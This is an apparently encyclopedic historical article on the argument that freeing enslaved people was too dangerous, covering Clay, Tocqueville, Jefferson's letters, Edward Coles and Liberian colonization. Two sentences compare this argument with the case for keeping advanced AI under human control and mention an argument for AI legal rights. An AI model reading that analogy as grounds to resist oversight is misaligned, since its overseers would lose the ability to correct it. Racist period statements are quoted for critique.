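# Fear of insurrection and revenge as an argument against freeing enslaved people, and its comparison with AI control

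## The argument that freeing enslaved people was too dangerous

Slavery ended in most of the Americas between the 1780s and the 1860s, after long political fights and several wars. Many of the people who resisted abolition agreed that slavery was unjust. But they expected freed people to kill or ruin their former owners in revenge, or to fight them for control of the country, and they concluded that slavery had to continue at least until somebody found a safe way to end it. Planters and politicians used this argument from fear in the Caribbean colonies and in the United States, and it shaped plans to postpone emancipation, to remove freed people and to police them more closely.

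### Slavery around 1790

In 1790 slavery was legal in nearly every European colony in the Americas and in most of the new United States. Its centre was the Caribbean sugar plantation. Petley's *Slaveholders and Revolution* reports that slave traders forced about eight and a half million Africans onto ships for the Americas between 1640 and 1807. About one in three sailed for the British Caribbean, and almost half of those were headed for Jamaica. The largest French sugar colony was Saint-Domingue, which occupied the western part of Hispaniola and later became Haiti.

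The enslaved share of the population differed greatly from place to place. The figures below for Saint-Domingue come from Country Studies, a Library of Congress series of national handbooks. Those for Jamaica come from *The History, Civil and Commercial, of the British Colonies* by Edwards, a Jamaican planter and politician. Those for the two American states come from the first federal census, and Teaching American History reprints most of them in *All Numbers are as Reported in the 1790 Census*.

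| Place | Total population | Enslaved people | Enslaved share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saint-Domingue, 1791 | 519,000 | about 452,000 | 87% |
| Jamaica, about 1790 | about 290,000 | about 250,000 | 86% |
| South Carolina, 1790 | 249,073 | 107,094 | 43% |
| Virginia, 1790 | 747,610 | 292,627 | 39% |

The Caribbean figures are rough. *A Colony Worth a Kingdom* (Ferrer 2014) gives over 85 percent for both colonies, while *The Horrible Lesson White Colonists Learned When Slaves Rebelled in Jamaica* (Burnard and Garrigus) puts the share well above 90 percent. By any of these estimates, a small white minority lived among people it worked brutally. Deaths on the sugar estates exceeded births, so planters kept buying new captives, and by 1791 most enslaved people in Saint-Domingue had been born in Africa.

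White colonists thought about their safety in terms of these ratios. Edwards estimated that most of the British islands had seven Black people for each white person, and believed that a "sense of common safety" united the whites across differences of wealth. As early as 1703, Jamaica's legislators tried to require one white person for every ten enslaved people up to the first twenty, and one for every twenty after that, according to Country Studies' *The Sugar Revolutions and Slavery*. Burnard recounts in *Kingston and the Memory of Slavery* that in 1793, when Parliament was considering ending the slave trade, a committee of the Jamaican assembly objected that this would shrink the white population and so "lessen its security".

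White people were the majority in both Virginia and South Carolina, so the fear there centered on particular districts where they were a minority, and on the future. *Total Slave Population by State, 1790-1860* lists census counts of 694,207 enslaved people in the United States in 1790 and 3,950,546 in 1860. People who thought the number of enslaved people made emancipation dangerous therefore had reason to think the danger grew every decade.

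### Terms and dates

Emancipation is the freeing by law of all enslaved people in a territory. Manumission is the freeing of individuals by their owners, which happened under slavery without ending it. At the time, "insurrection" meant an organized armed rising of enslaved people.

Opponents of slavery disagreed about how quickly it should end. Gradualists wanted it to end in stages, after some preparation, while immediatists wanted it to end at once. The gradualists' model was Pennsylvania's 1780 law, which kept people already enslaved in slavery for life but freed children born after a set date when they turned twenty-eight. British antislavery leaders lost patience with gradualism and began demanding immediate abolition in 1830–31, as the Economic History Society notes in *Demographic trends in late-slavery Jamaica, 1817-32*.

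Both sides drew their evidence from a run of revolts and laws, many of which Grant (2009) recounts in a review of Edward Rugemer's book on the Caribbean roots of the American Civil War:

- 1791: Enslaved people rise in northern Saint-Domingue, and the Haitian Revolution begins.
- 1804: The victors found the independent state of Haiti.
- 1807: The British Parliament abolishes the slave trade but leaves slavery in place.
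- 1816: Enslaved people rebel in Barbados.
- 1820: The American Colonization Society sends its first settlers to West Africa, the start of what became Liberia.
- 1823: Enslaved people rebel in Demerara, a British colony on the coast of South America.
- 1831: Nat Turner leads an insurrection in Virginia in August. On 27 December a fire on a Jamaican estate opens the rising that is the subject of *The Jamaica Slave Rebellion of 1831* (1968).
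- 1833: Parliament abolishes slavery in most British colonies, with effect from 1 August 1834.
- 1834–1838: Most of the people whom that law freed must go on working for their former owners, under a system called apprenticeship.
- 1861: The American Civil War begins.
- 1863: President Lincoln declares enslaved people free in the areas still in rebellion.
- 1865: The Thirteenth Amendment ends slavery throughout the United States.

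### The five premises

Henry Clay and Alexis de Tocqueville set out almost all of the argument in the 1830s. Clay, a Kentucky senator who held enslaved people, spoke against the abolitionists in February 1839 in his *Speech on the Subject of Abolition Petitions*. Tocqueville, a French political writer who had toured the United States and had no stake in its slavery, published the first volume of *Democracy in America* in 1835. The wording below draws on these two works.

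1. *Enslaved people have cause for revenge, and the will to take it.* Clay predicted a struggle "embittered by all the recollections of the past". Tocqueville also looked to what would follow emancipation: white Americans would refuse freed people civil rights, and freed people would rebel against the refusal.
2. *Freedom would give them the means.* Under slavery they had no land, wealth or schooling. A free person has to acquire some of these to live at all, Tocqueville reasoned, and with education would come an understanding of the wrong and of possible remedies. In the South freed people would also have numbers.
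3. *The harm would be catastrophic.* Both men foresaw a civil war that might end with the destruction of one race or the other.
4. *Self-preservation outweighs justice.* Clay told the Senate that he preferred the liberty of his own race to that of any other, and called slavery an exception to American liberty that arose from "a stern and inexorable necessity".
5. *No safe way of freeing them exists.* Clay said that nobody had yet devised a practical scheme for separating the races. Tocqueville thought that the ships to Liberia could never keep pace with births, and that every halfway measure would end in war.

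The conclusion depends on all five premises. Premises 1 to 3 are predictions, so events could support or undermine them. Premise 5 is a claim about the available options, and a single workable plan would refute it.

Premise 4 is a stronger moral judgement than it may look. Ordinary self-defence permits force against an attacker, but most enslaved people had attacked nobody. The premise allowed others to hold them, and their children after them, for what some of them might do. Clay made this easier to accept by arguing that slavery was better "for both parties", since the war might well exterminate the Black population. Tocqueville's forecast gave that some support, because he thought white people would probably succumb in the West Indies and Black people on the mainland. If so, the catastrophe in premise 3 threatened enslaved people in the United States more than their owners, and keeping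 them in bondage could pass for a kind of protection, though neither man reported asking them whether they wanted it.

The five premises also leave a comparison unstated. The danger of freeing people is a reason to keep slavery only if keeping it is safer. Clay believed that it was, and pointed to fifty years of prosperity that slavery had hardly disturbed. Caribbean planters had once been as confident. In 1760 enslaved Jamaicans launched Tacky's Rebellion, which came close to success. Burnard and Garrigus argue that the planters learned from its defeat that repression worked, and that with constant vigilance they could live in safety. Planters in Saint-Domingue wanted the same freedom to use repression shortly before the Haitian Revolution began.

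Tocqueville saw two courses open to white Southerners. They could free enslaved people and mix with them as one people, or stay apart from them and keep them enslaved for as long as possible. White Southerners refused to emancipate, he wrote, because they had ruled out mixing. On his account, much of the danger came from their own refusal to mix. Premise 5 then means that no safe way existed that white Southerners would accept, which is a much weaker claim than that no safe way existed at all.

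### How it differed from other defences of slavery

Someone could accept all five premises and still think slavery was wrong. Clay told the Senate that he was "no friend of slavery" and wanted liberty for everyone wherever it was safe and practicable. Tocqueville called the principle of slavery "execrable" but thought slavery was a question of life and death for Southern slaveholders. Thomas Jefferson had argued in the 1780s that slavery was unjust but that freedom would bring a race war. Americans knew this position as the view that slavery was a necessary evil. Grant, following Rugemer, describes how Southern opinion moved away from it towards the doctrine of Senator John C. Calhoun of South Carolina that slavery was a "positive good".

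Clay regarded slavery as a necessary evil, and he was willing to say where it was not necessary. He would have voted for Pennsylvania's emancipation law because he thought Black people could never have gained the upper hand there; fewer than one Pennsylvanian in a hundred was enslaved in 1790. He had favoured gradual emancipation in Kentucky around 1798 because he judged the enslaved share, which had been about 17 percent in 1790, small enough for safety. He would oppose any plan, gradual or immediate, in the cotton and sugar states of the South. His test was the ratio of the two populations, and he applied it with some consistency, but the places with the most enslaved people could not pass it.

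William Lloyd Garrison, the best known of the American immediatists, thought this position was incoherent. In a March 1849 letter to Clay (published as *Henry Clay* on the website Reading Garrison's Letters), he asked why anyone should deplore the continuance of slavery if ending it at once would be a disaster. This objection fails as logic, because people often regret necessary things. It has more force as a criticism of conduct, because a man who says he deplores slavery but believes public safety depends on it has committed himself to doing nothing to end it.

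Speakers who argued from fear often used other defences of slavery too. Clay devoted several pages of his speech to property. He declared that whatever the law calls property is property, and valued three million enslaved people at 400 dollars each, or 1.2 billion dollars in total. Compensation could answer that objection, at least in principle. Parliament had voted twenty million pounds to compensate the West Indian owners, and Clay told the abolitionists to raise a fund of their own. But compensation would not have answered the argument from fear, because even fully compensated owners would still have had the freed people as neighbours.

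Profit was a separate motive from fear. Tocqueville reported that many Southerners admitted slavery was bad for their own prosperity but were convinced that they held their lives "upon no other tenure". The two motives could also conflict, and there is evidence that slaveholders often put profit first. Jamaican planters tended to pay the fines under the 1703 law and its successors instead of hiring the white servants who were meant to protect them. After 1791, Cuban planters rushed to take over Saint-Domingue's sugar market and bought captives in unprecedented numbers. *An Excess of Communication* (Ferrer 2014) shows that they did so with the example of a successful Black revolution constantly in mind. This evidence shows that many slaveholders tolerated the danger when they could profit from it, though it doesn't prove that their fear was insincere.

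Defenders of slavery who relied on scripture held that God had sanctioned it, which would make it legitimate even if emancipation were safe. Clay also appealed to Providence, but to argue that the races should live apart. He said he did not need to claim that God intended one race to hold the other in perpetual bondage.

### Four responses

The argument from fear drew four main responses. Supporters of colonization proposed sending freed Black people out of the country, mainly to Liberia, so that they would not live alongside white people. Gradualists proposed delaying emancipation so that a generation could grow up prepared for freedom. Legislators in slaveholding territories tightened the slave codes, the laws that governed enslaved people's movement, assembly, education and punishment. Abolitionists replied that slavery itself was the danger, because its injustice and brutality caused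 insurrections, and that the safe course was to end it.

Writers on artificial intelligence have recently made this comparison because the case for keeping advanced AI systems under human control rests on a similar forecast of what they might do without it. Another reason is that some writers, including Salib and Goldstein (2026) in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue that people would be safer if such systems had legal rights.

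## Jefferson's case: slavery is unjust but freedom would bring a race war

Thomas Jefferson argued that freeing enslaved people would lead to a race war about fifty years before Clay and Tocqueville made similar arguments. He drafted the Declaration of Independence, served as president from 1801 to 1809, and lived all his life on the labour of enslaved people in Virginia. He condemned slavery more harshly than Clay did. He published his prediction only once, in a book, but returned to it in private letters over the next four decades.

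### The forecast in *Notes on the State of Virginia*

Jefferson wrote *Notes on the State of Virginia* (1785) in the early 1780s to answer a French diplomat's questions about his state. In Query XIV, on the laws, he described an emancipation plan that he and his colleagues meant to propose as an amendment when the legislature revised its legal code. It would have freed everyone born into slavery after the law passed. The state would have paid to train them in farming, crafts or sciences, women until eighteen and men until twenty-one. Then it would have sent them to a colony with weapons, tools, seeds and livestock, recognized them as an independent people, and protected them until they could protect themselves. Ships would have brought an equal number of white settlers to Virginia to replace them.

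Jefferson expected readers to ask why Virginia should go to this expense when it could keep freed people as members of the state. He replied that the population would split into parties, producing convulsions that would probably end only in "the extermination of the one or the other race". The causes he listed were white people's deep-seated prejudices, Black people's "ten thousand recollections" of the injuries they had suffered, fresh provocations, and differences that he believed nature had made between the races.

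He called these objections political. He then added several pages of what he called physical and moral objections, arguing, "as a suspicion only", that Black people were inferior in body and mind. He concluded that a freed person had to be removed "beyond the reach of mixture". Jefferson therefore had two separate reasons for removing freed people, and proof that they would live peacefully in Virginia would have answered only the one about safety.

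In Query XVIII of *Notes on the State of Virginia*, Jefferson described how slavery affected Virginians' character. He wrote that it made despots of one half of the people and enemies of the other, and that enslaved people could not love a country in which they lived and laboured for somebody else. Given their numbers, he thought they could trade places with their masters through natural causes alone, and that in such a contest the Almighty had "no attribute which can take side with us". He hoped that emancipation would come "with the consent of the masters, rather than by their extirpation". The proslavery professor Thomas Dew later attacked the passage.

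Together the two queries make a stronger case than Query XIV alone. Jefferson's forecast of a race war required only that enslaved people respond to injury as other people do, not that they be vicious. In Query XIV he blamed their thefts on their situation, and asked whether a man might not justly take a little from someone "who has taken all from him". He also conceded that slavery was dangerous, so he could not recommend simply keeping it.

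### The letters, 1791 to 1814

The rising in Saint-Domingue in August 1791 gave Jefferson, then secretary of state, an example to consider. *St. Domingue (Haiti)*, compiled by researchers at Monticello, his former plantation, includes many of his later remarks on it. Within weeks of the rising, the American consul, Sylvanus Bourne, wrote to him that the rebels' plan showed "bitter resentment for former injuries". Bourne blamed slavery for the disaster and hoped that the United States would lead the way to a general emancipation. But by July 1793 Jefferson was telling James Monroe that Virginians' children would certainly have to wade through "bloody scenes", and that the whites would sooner or later lose all the West Indian islands, though in fact no other island expelled its white population.

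Jefferson wrote with most urgency to St. George Tucker, a Virginia judge who had sent him a pamphlet proposing gradual emancipation. In the letter, dated 28 August 1797 and included in *The Correspondence of Thomas Jefferson*, he treated the fear of insurrection as a reason to begin freeing people quickly. He thought that events in Saint-Domingue might prepare white Virginians for a peaceful settlement, and might also provide somewhere to send the people they freed. But he warned that if Virginia did nothing soon, "we shall be the murderers of our own children", and that each day of delay reduced the time available for an orderly emancipation.

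Fear also led him to favour tighter control. In 1799 Congress was considering trade with Toussaint Louverture, the Black general who then governed much of Saint-Domingue. Jefferson warned James Madison to expect "black crews, supercargoes & missionaries" in the Southern states, and feared they would bring the "combustion" with them. Yet in 1801 he told Monroe that Black people on the island had organized themselves "under regular laws & government", and recommended it as a place of exile for rebels from Virginia. He thought attacks from there on the American coast were improbable because the United States was so much stronger. He feared freed people far more as neighbours than as a foreign nation, which explains why his plan could include giving them weapons.

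On 31 July 1814 Edward Coles, a 27-year-old Virginian who worked as President Madison's secretary, wrote to Jefferson and begged him to devise a plan of gradual emancipation and put his reputation behind it. Coles added that he had already decided not to hold people in slavery himself, and that this would force him to leave Virginia.

Jefferson replied warmly on 25 August 1814 but declined to help. He wrote that emancipation was coming, either through white Virginians' own efforts or through "the blood process of St Domingo". Britain, then at war with the United States, might set off a rising by offering enslaved people asylum and arms. He still thought his old plan was the best. But he said he was too old to lead the effort, and he advised Coles to stay in Virginia, treat the people he enslaved well, and argue for emancipation "softly but steadily".

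Jefferson also gave Coles a different reason not to free everyone at once and let them stay. He claimed that people raised in slavery, with no need to plan ahead, were "as incapable as children of taking care of themselves", and that freed people lived by idleness and theft. This fits poorly with his forecast of a race war, because people so helpless would be weak opponents, though both claims could be true if white people did the exterminating. The two claims also call for different remedies. Jefferson's plan assumed that schooling could prepare people to support themselves, but he never suggested that it could erase their memories of slavery.

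### The wolf by the ear

Jefferson's best-known phrase about slavery came out of a dispute over Missouri. In 1819, when the territory was applying for statehood, Representative James Tallmadge of New York proposed admitting it only if it barred people from bringing in more enslaved people and freed children born into slavery there after statehood when they turned twenty-five. Southern members fought the proposal for a year. In March 1820 Congress agreed to admit Missouri with slavery and Maine without it, and banned slavery from the rest of the Louisiana Purchase north of latitude 36°30′.

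John Holmes, a congressman from Maine who had sided with the South, sent Jefferson a public defence of his vote. Jefferson replied on 22 April 1820 that the Missouri question had alarmed him "like a fire bell in the night". He feared that a geographical line that coincided with a moral principle would destroy the Union. He said he would gladly give up the people he enslaved if "a general emancipation and expatriation" were possible. As things stood, he wrote, white Southerners had "the wolf by the ear" and could neither keep hold of it "nor safely let him go". He described the choice as one between justice and self-preservation.

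Berkes (2007), in *Wolf by the ear (Quotation)*, traces Jefferson's wolf image to the Roman biographer Suetonius, whose works Jefferson owned in a 1718 edition. Suetonius wrote that the emperor Tiberius, hesitating because he saw danger on every side, often said he was holding a wolf by the ears. A modern edition traces the saying back to a Greek proverb. The phrase classically describes a person for whom every course is dangerous, and Jefferson used it in that sense. He said that white Southerners could not go on holding the wolf, so the phrase does not support permanent slavery.

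Jefferson compared slavery to holding a wolf by the ear again four years later, aged 81, in a letter to the poet Lydia Huntley Sigourney. He felt "the danger of either holding or letting him loose", could see no way out, and trusted that later generations and providence would find one. The letter also discussed the treatment of Native Americans. According to the Morgan Library, which holds his draft, Jefferson wrote that the recent war had left the Native survivors in the South with an implacable hatred of the Americans.

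That remark shows why the wolf is a poor metaphor for enslaved people. A wolf is dangerous by nature, but Jefferson believed that enslaved people were dangerous to white Virginians because of what white Virginians had done to them and might keep doing after slavery ended.

### Jefferson and the five premises

Jefferson agreed with Clay and Tocqueville that enslaved people had cause for revenge and that a race war would be catastrophic. He agreed less with their premise that freedom would give enslaved people the means to rebel. In Query XVIII he thought it possible that they would overthrow their masters without divine help, and in 1814 he thought the British might arm them if Britain gained a permanent base in the country. If people might win while still enslaved, slavery gave white Virginians much less protection.

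Jefferson was evasive about whether self-preservation outweighs justice. In his letter to Holmes, he put one in each scale without saying outright which was heavier, although "nor safely let him go" implies that safety had to come first for the time being. Clay openly ranked the liberty of his own race above that of others, but Jefferson had trouble claiming a right to take the masters' side because he thought that God could not take it.

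Jefferson disagreed with Clay most clearly over whether enslaved people could be freed safely. He believed they could if they then left the country, and he told Holmes that this might work "gradually, and with due sacrifices". His premises therefore imply, unlike Clay's, that Virginia should begin at once to free the next generation and send it abroad. To justify waiting, Jefferson also had to claim that white Virginians would not yet agree to any such plan, which meant that people would stay enslaved because slaveholders were unwilling to free them.

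### Two causes of conflict

Jefferson's forecast of a race war combined two causes with different moral consequences. One was Black people's memory of the injuries they had suffered. If freed people attacked their former owners in revenge, white Virginians could reasonably say they feared for their lives. The other was white prejudice, which Jefferson listed first. If white people refused to live with freed people as equals and abused them until they fought back, they would have helped create the danger they claimed to be defending themselves against. White Virginians who expected to provoke a war in this way could not fairly cite it as a reason to keep Black people enslaved.

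The two causes also call for different responses. Each further year of slavery gave enslaved people more injuries to remember, so the fear of revenge was a reason to end slavery early and make amends. Jefferson's plan offered freed people schooling, tools and protection, but only if they left. The obvious response to white prejudice was to restrain white people by law, or at least to argue with them, but he proposed neither. According to Poplar Forest, the museum at his second plantation, he introduced a bill to bar free Black people from staying in Virginia. His pages on racial inferiority also gave educated readers further grounds for a prejudice he had listed as a cause of war.

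Jefferson's account of Black memory was also inconsistent. Soon after writing of Black people's "ten thousand recollections" of injuries, he claimed that their afflictions were "less felt, and sooner forgotten with them". If he was right, resentment would fade soon after slavery ended, leaving white prejudice as the main cause of conflict. A defender could reply that people may recover from grief and still remember who caused it, and Jefferson did rate Black people's memory equal to that of whites. But he never reconciled the two statements.

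### Would spreading slavery have helped to end it?

In the letter to Holmes, Jefferson also argued against keeping slavery out of new states. He reasoned that moving enslaved people from one state to another would not enslave anyone who was not already enslaved. Spreading them over a larger area, he wrote, would make them "individually happier" and make emancipation easier, because more white people would share the burden of carrying it out.

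The idea follows from the argument from fear. If emancipation was dangerous where enslaved people were numerous, lowering their share of the population in each place should have reduced the danger. Clay later used the same reasoning when he argued that emancipation was acceptable where the enslaved share was small. The Northern states were also some evidence for this reasoning, since they had few enslaved people and had all passed laws to end slavery by 1804.

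According to census figures, the enslaved share of Virginia's population fell from 39 percent in 1790 to 31 percent in 1860, but the state kept slavery. Missouri, where about 10 percent of the population was enslaved in 1860, ended slavery only in 1865, near the end of the Civil War. Delaware, where the share was less than 2 percent, kept it until the Thirteenth Amendment later that year. A small enslaved population may have made abolition easier, but it was clearly not enough to bring it about. In other states the share rose, from 43 to 57 percent in South Carolina and to 55 percent in the newer cotton state of Mississippi.

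Jefferson's reasoning works best if the number of enslaved people stays roughly fixed. The number in the United States grew more than fivefold between 1790 and 1860, so slavery could spread west and become more concentrated in parts of the South at the same time. Jefferson claimed that moving enslaved people enslaved nobody new, but he left out the children born to them in places where Congress might have banned slavery. New plantations also raised the price of enslaved people, which made owners in the older states less willing to free them. Liberty Fund (2025) observes that some Virginians may have supported a ban on importing captives simply to raise the value of the people they already held. Owners who moved people west often separated them from their families, which makes Jefferson's claim about their happiness hard to believe.

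In 1784 Jefferson had himself drafted a clause to bar slavery from all the western territories after 1800, which Congress narrowly rejected. Like his plan in Query XIV, Tallmadge's proposal for Missouri would have freed people born after a certain date once they grew up, but it did not require them to leave. Jefferson objected that only the states could regulate slavery and predicted that Northern restraint would calm the dispute. Instead, the dispute over slavery in the West grew until the Union broke apart. Monticello's *Thomas Jefferson's Attitudes Toward Slavery* says he predicted a race war if enslaved people became free on American soil and a civil war if they did not, and notes that the second prediction came true.

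### What Coles did

Coles did not accept that the work belonged to the young. He replied to Jefferson on 26 September 1814 that only respected older men could move public opinion on such a subject, and that Benjamin Franklin had still been hard at work at an older age than Jefferson was then. Coles doubted he could achieve anything in Virginia, so he planned to take the people he held to the country north-west of the Ohio River and free them.

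It took him nearly five years. According to Encyclopedia Virginia's *Edward Coles (1786–1868)*, his family opposed him, his plantation was slow to sell, and a Virginia law of 1806 required newly freed people to leave the state within twelve months. In April 1819 he gathered seventeen people, eleven of them children, on flatboats near Pittsburgh and told them they were free. Two elderly women had stayed behind because Coles's relatives owned their husbands. In Illinois he gave land to the three main families. He later became governor and helped defeat an attempt to make slavery fully legal there.

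The settlement that grew from these families, east of Edwardsville, lasted until about 1900. Madison Historical's *Pin Oak Colony* (2021) puts its peak population at 300. Robinson, a historian whose ancestors lived there, records Methodist and Baptist churches and a school that once had eighty students. He also writes that Illinois barred free Black people from voting or testifying in court, required them to carry freedom papers, and let officials whip those caught in groups.

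What happened to seventeen people in a mostly white state cannot show what would have happened if Virginia had freed several hundred thousand. Jefferson could also point out that Coles had to take them out of Virginia, which was close to Jefferson's own advice that freed people be removed. But the settlement is strong evidence against his claim that freed people were as helpless as children. It also shows that he gave Coles bad advice, because even if Virginia as a whole could not safely free people, an individual owner could take the people he held to a free state and free them there, though he would have to give up a lot to do it.

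### Jefferson's conduct and his sincerity

Jefferson freed very few people. He freed five in his will, according to Monticello, and seven in total, according to Poplar Forest, all from the Hemings family. He died in July 1826 owing $107,000, and six months later his executors began selling his property, including 130 men, women and children. His debts gave him an obvious interest in believing that he could not free the people he held. They also limited his ability to do so, because his creditors had a claim on those people.

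One offer came close to meeting Jefferson's stated conditions. Thaddeus Kosciuszko, a Polish officer who had fought in the American Revolution, left him about $20,000 to free people at Monticello and send them wherever Jefferson chose, with equipment to start new lives. At the prices HistoryNet gives, the money would have bought freedom for at least forty people, not counting the cost of their journey. After Kosciuszko died in 1817, Jefferson declined to carry out the will. He might not have succeeded had he tried, since Kosciuszko had written other wills and his relatives fought over the estate for decades. Still, the money was meant to pay for both emancipation and removal, and Jefferson had told Holmes that he would give up his property without a second thought to achieve both.

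Historians disagree about this record. Liberty Fund's sympathetic essay presents Jefferson as a reformer who repeatedly met racism and resistance in the Virginia legislature. Finkelman, in *Thomas Jefferson and Antislavery*, treats his antislavery reputation as a myth. Smithsonian Magazine's *The Dark Side of Thomas Jefferson* quotes the historian David Brion Davis, who ranked Jefferson among the first statesmen anywhere to propose concrete measures against slavery, but found that Jefferson kept an "immense silence" from the 1790s on. The article itself argues that Jefferson came to rationalize slavery as he managed Monticello. His 1797 letter to Tucker shows that he still feared delay, at least in private, but it does little to rebut Davis's criticism, because by then Jefferson had largely stopped working for emancipation.

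Jefferson's sincerity does not settle whether his forecast was right. Tocqueville, who was not a slaveholder, expected much the same war, and Jefferson was wrong about the other West Indian islands. But his financial interest is a good reason to look for evidence that does not depend on his judgement, and Virginia offered some. After the state made manumission easier in 1782, its free Black population grew to about 13,000 in 1790 and more than 30,000 in 1810, and no race war followed. These people were too few, and too closely restricted by law, to show what a general emancipation would bring. Still, many of them had suffered the same injuries that Jefferson expected freed people to avenge, and his letters on the danger mention them mainly as idlers and thieves.

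## Freeing people by sending them away: colonization schemes

Colonization was the main attempt to answer the fifth premise, that there was no safe way to free enslaved people. If freed people lived across an ocean, they could not take revenge on their former owners. Jefferson had proposed removal in the 1780s, and from 1816 a national society tried to carry it out.

To work as a safety plan, colonization had to move people out faster than the enslaved population grew, and to a place where they could survive. It also needed their agreement, or enough force to remove them without it.

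### The American Colonization Society

Robert Finley, a Presbyterian minister from New Jersey, brought the founders of the American Colonization Society together in Washington in December 1816. Henry Clay chaired the first meeting. The members elected Bushrod Washington, a Supreme Court justice and nephew of George Washington, as president. Their constitution committed them to colonizing free people of colour, with their consent, in Africa or wherever else Congress thought best. It contained no proposal for people who were still enslaved.

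This silence let people with opposite aims join the Society. Finley hoped that owners would free more people once there was somewhere to send them. Clay assured the meeting that the Society would leave emancipation alone, and called free Black Americans a "useless and pernicious, if not dangerous" part of the population. John Randolph, a Virginia congressman, argued that removing them would strengthen owners' hold on enslaved people.

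Randolph's reasoning was still in use in Virginia in January 1832, when the state legislator William Brodnax proposed deporting free Black people first. In his address, which Encyclopedia Virginia reprints as *Speech by William H. Brodnax to the House of Delegates*, he said their example made enslaved people "restless and dissatisfied", though he left open whether they had ever plotted a revolt. Finley saw colonization as a way out of slavery, while Randolph saw it as a security measure that would help slavery last.

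The Society's promise to take only willing emigrants was also weaker than it looked. Brodnax expected a law for compulsory deportation. He also predicted that harsher police rules, which he thought necessary anyway, would increase "voluntary" removals.

### "Brethren" and home: the Philadelphia meeting

In January 1817, within weeks of the Society's founding, about three thousand Black Philadelphians met at Bethel Church to discuss it. James Forten, a rich sailmaker, chaired the meeting. He privately thought that Black people would never become a nation until they separated from white people, and several ministers present leaned the same way. But when he asked who favoured going to Africa, nobody did, and the shout against it was enormous. Forten told a friend the result and said the crowd believed slaveholders wanted free Black people gone to make their own property safer, which was the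 argument Randolph had made the month before.

In their resolutions, those at the meeting claimed America as their home. They said that their ancestors, though brought there by force, had been its first successful cultivators, and that they were entitled, as descendants, to a share in what that labour had produced. They also declared that they would never voluntarily separate themselves from enslaved people, whom they called their brethren in suffering and in wrong.

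A second Philadelphia address, that August, predicted that owners would send away the people most likely to resist, keep the submissive ones, and treat them more harshly once their smaller numbers no longer caused alarm. This is a serious objection to colonization as a route to freedom, because if fear was one of the few pressures on slaveholders to end slavery, a scheme that relieved the fear without freeing many people would remove that pressure.

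Black Americans' claim to a home in the United States was more basic, because it would have held even if the Society had been entirely sincere. Most of them had been born there by then. David Walker, a Black Bostonian, wrote in 1829 that America was more their country than the whites', since they had enriched it with their "blood and tears". Anyone who accepts this has to count exile as an injury to the people sent away, even if it made white people safer.

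### Black Americans who wanted to leave

Some Black Americans chose to go. Paul Cuffe, the friend Forten wrote to, was a Massachusetts shipowner of African and Native descent who had carried 38 emigrants to the British colony of Sierra Leone in 1815–16, largely at his own expense. Lott Cary, a Baptist preacher in Richmond who had bought his own freedom, left for West Africa in 1821 because he wanted to live where people would judge him on merit and not complexion. John Russwurm, who had co-founded the first Black newspaper in the United States, came to favor emigration to Liberia in 1829 after deciding that Black people would never enjoy full citizenship at home.

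These emigrationists shared half of Jefferson's forecast, that white prejudice would outlast slavery, but they concluded that Black people needed protection from white people. They also cared who ran the project. In the mid-1820s several thousand people left for Haiti, whose Black government had offered to pay their passage, though many later came back. Martin Delany, the best-known emigrationist of the 1850s, urged Black Americans to settle elsewhere in the Americas and despised the Society and its colony.

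### Liberia and its dead

The Society's first ship, the *Elizabeth*, sailed in early 1820 with three agents and about eighty emigrants. All three agents and twenty of the emigrants soon died. Thomas Dew, who taught at the College of William and Mary in Virginia and published his case against emancipation in 1832, remarked in *Professor Dew on Slavery* that this death rate was higher than that of the Middle Passage, the slave ships' crossing from Africa. In December 1821 an American naval officer and a Society agent obtained land at Cape Mesurado from local rulers, by most accounts at gunpoint. Gunpowder and firearms made up a good part of the price.

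The colony, which the Society named Liberia in 1824, grew slowly. Brodnax put its population at about 2,400 in 1832. According to the historian Randal Jelks, the Society gave it too little money, the federal government did not firmly back it, and relations with the Mandingo, Kru, Vai and Dei peoples worsened as more settlers arrived. The settlers had left partly because whites thought two races could not share a country, but they now had to share one with peoples who had not invited them. Dew saw this irony and predicted wars of extermination.

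Most of the deaths came from disease, especially malaria. In *A quantitative analysis of Liberian colonization from 1820 to 1843*, Shick (1971) used the roll of emigrants that the Senate printed in 1844 to count 4,571 arrivals between 1820 and 1843. Only 1,819 of them were still living in the settlements in 1843. Some of the others had moved away, but Shick attributes the decline overwhelmingly to deaths after arrival.

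The demographer Antonio McDaniel, in *Swing Low, Sweet Chariot*, found that the emigrants died at unprecedented rates. A comparative table, *Estimates of Life Expectancy in Various High Mortality Populations*, includes life expectancies from his earlier work: 2.2 years for female immigrants and 1.7 for male immigrants, against 17.3 for enslaved people in Trinidad. These figures give the expected lifespan of an imaginary newborn who faced the settlers' death rates at every age, not the time a typical settler survived. A second set of figures in the table is far higher, at 25.8 and 23.9 years, and appears to leave out the first months after arrival, when most of the deaths occurred.

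One Virginia group's experience fits that pattern. According to Cardinal News' *The graveyards always look fresh* (2022), the Society could not afford to maintain the building at Caldwell where the emigrants were supposed to wait out their first fevers, so they stayed in crowded Monrovia. Polly Crockett and her adult son died within a month. More than fifty people died so quickly that the Society tried to deny it.

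White supporters had expected Black emigrants to thrive. Brodnax told the Virginia legislature that nature had fitted their constitutions to the African climate. Shick and McDaniel both reject this racial explanation of health. Immunity depended on the diseases a person had grown up with, and a Black family that had lived in Virginia for generations had little more protection against West African malaria than its white neighbours had.

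### The arithmetic

Jefferson estimated the cost of colonization in a letter of 4 February 1824 to Jared Sparks, a magazine editor, which Monticello publishes as *Extract from Thomas Jefferson to Jared Sparks*. He began with a million and a half enslaved people and expected their number to double over the twenty-five years he allowed for sending them away. Three million people at an average of $200 each came to $600 million, and passage, tools and a year's food and clothing would add $300 million. The total of $900 million came to $36 million a year, when the federal government's annual revenue was about $19 million. Jefferson found it "impossible to look at the question a second time".

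Jefferson therefore returned to his old plan of freeing only children not yet born. He valued a newborn at $12.50, which cut the purchase bill from $600 million to $37.5 million, and he thought many owners would ask for nothing. The children would stay with their mothers until their labour was worth their keep, then work until they were old enough to deport. Fifty ships of 400 tons, sailing constantly to Haiti, would carry the yearly increase of 60,000 people, while the older generation remained enslaved and died out. Sales of public land would pay for it. In *Jefferson to Thomas Humphreys* (1817), he had agreed entirely with a settlement on the African coast, but he now called Africa impossible as a home for the whole population.

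The cheaper plan saved money by taking children from their parents. Jefferson acknowledged that this would raise "some scruples of humanity" but dismissed them as straining at a gnat. He also warned Sparks not to wait, because the plan depended on acting while enslaved people were still too weak to refuse. A million and a half were within white control, he wrote, but once they numbered six million, with a million fighting men among them, they "will say 'we will not go.'"

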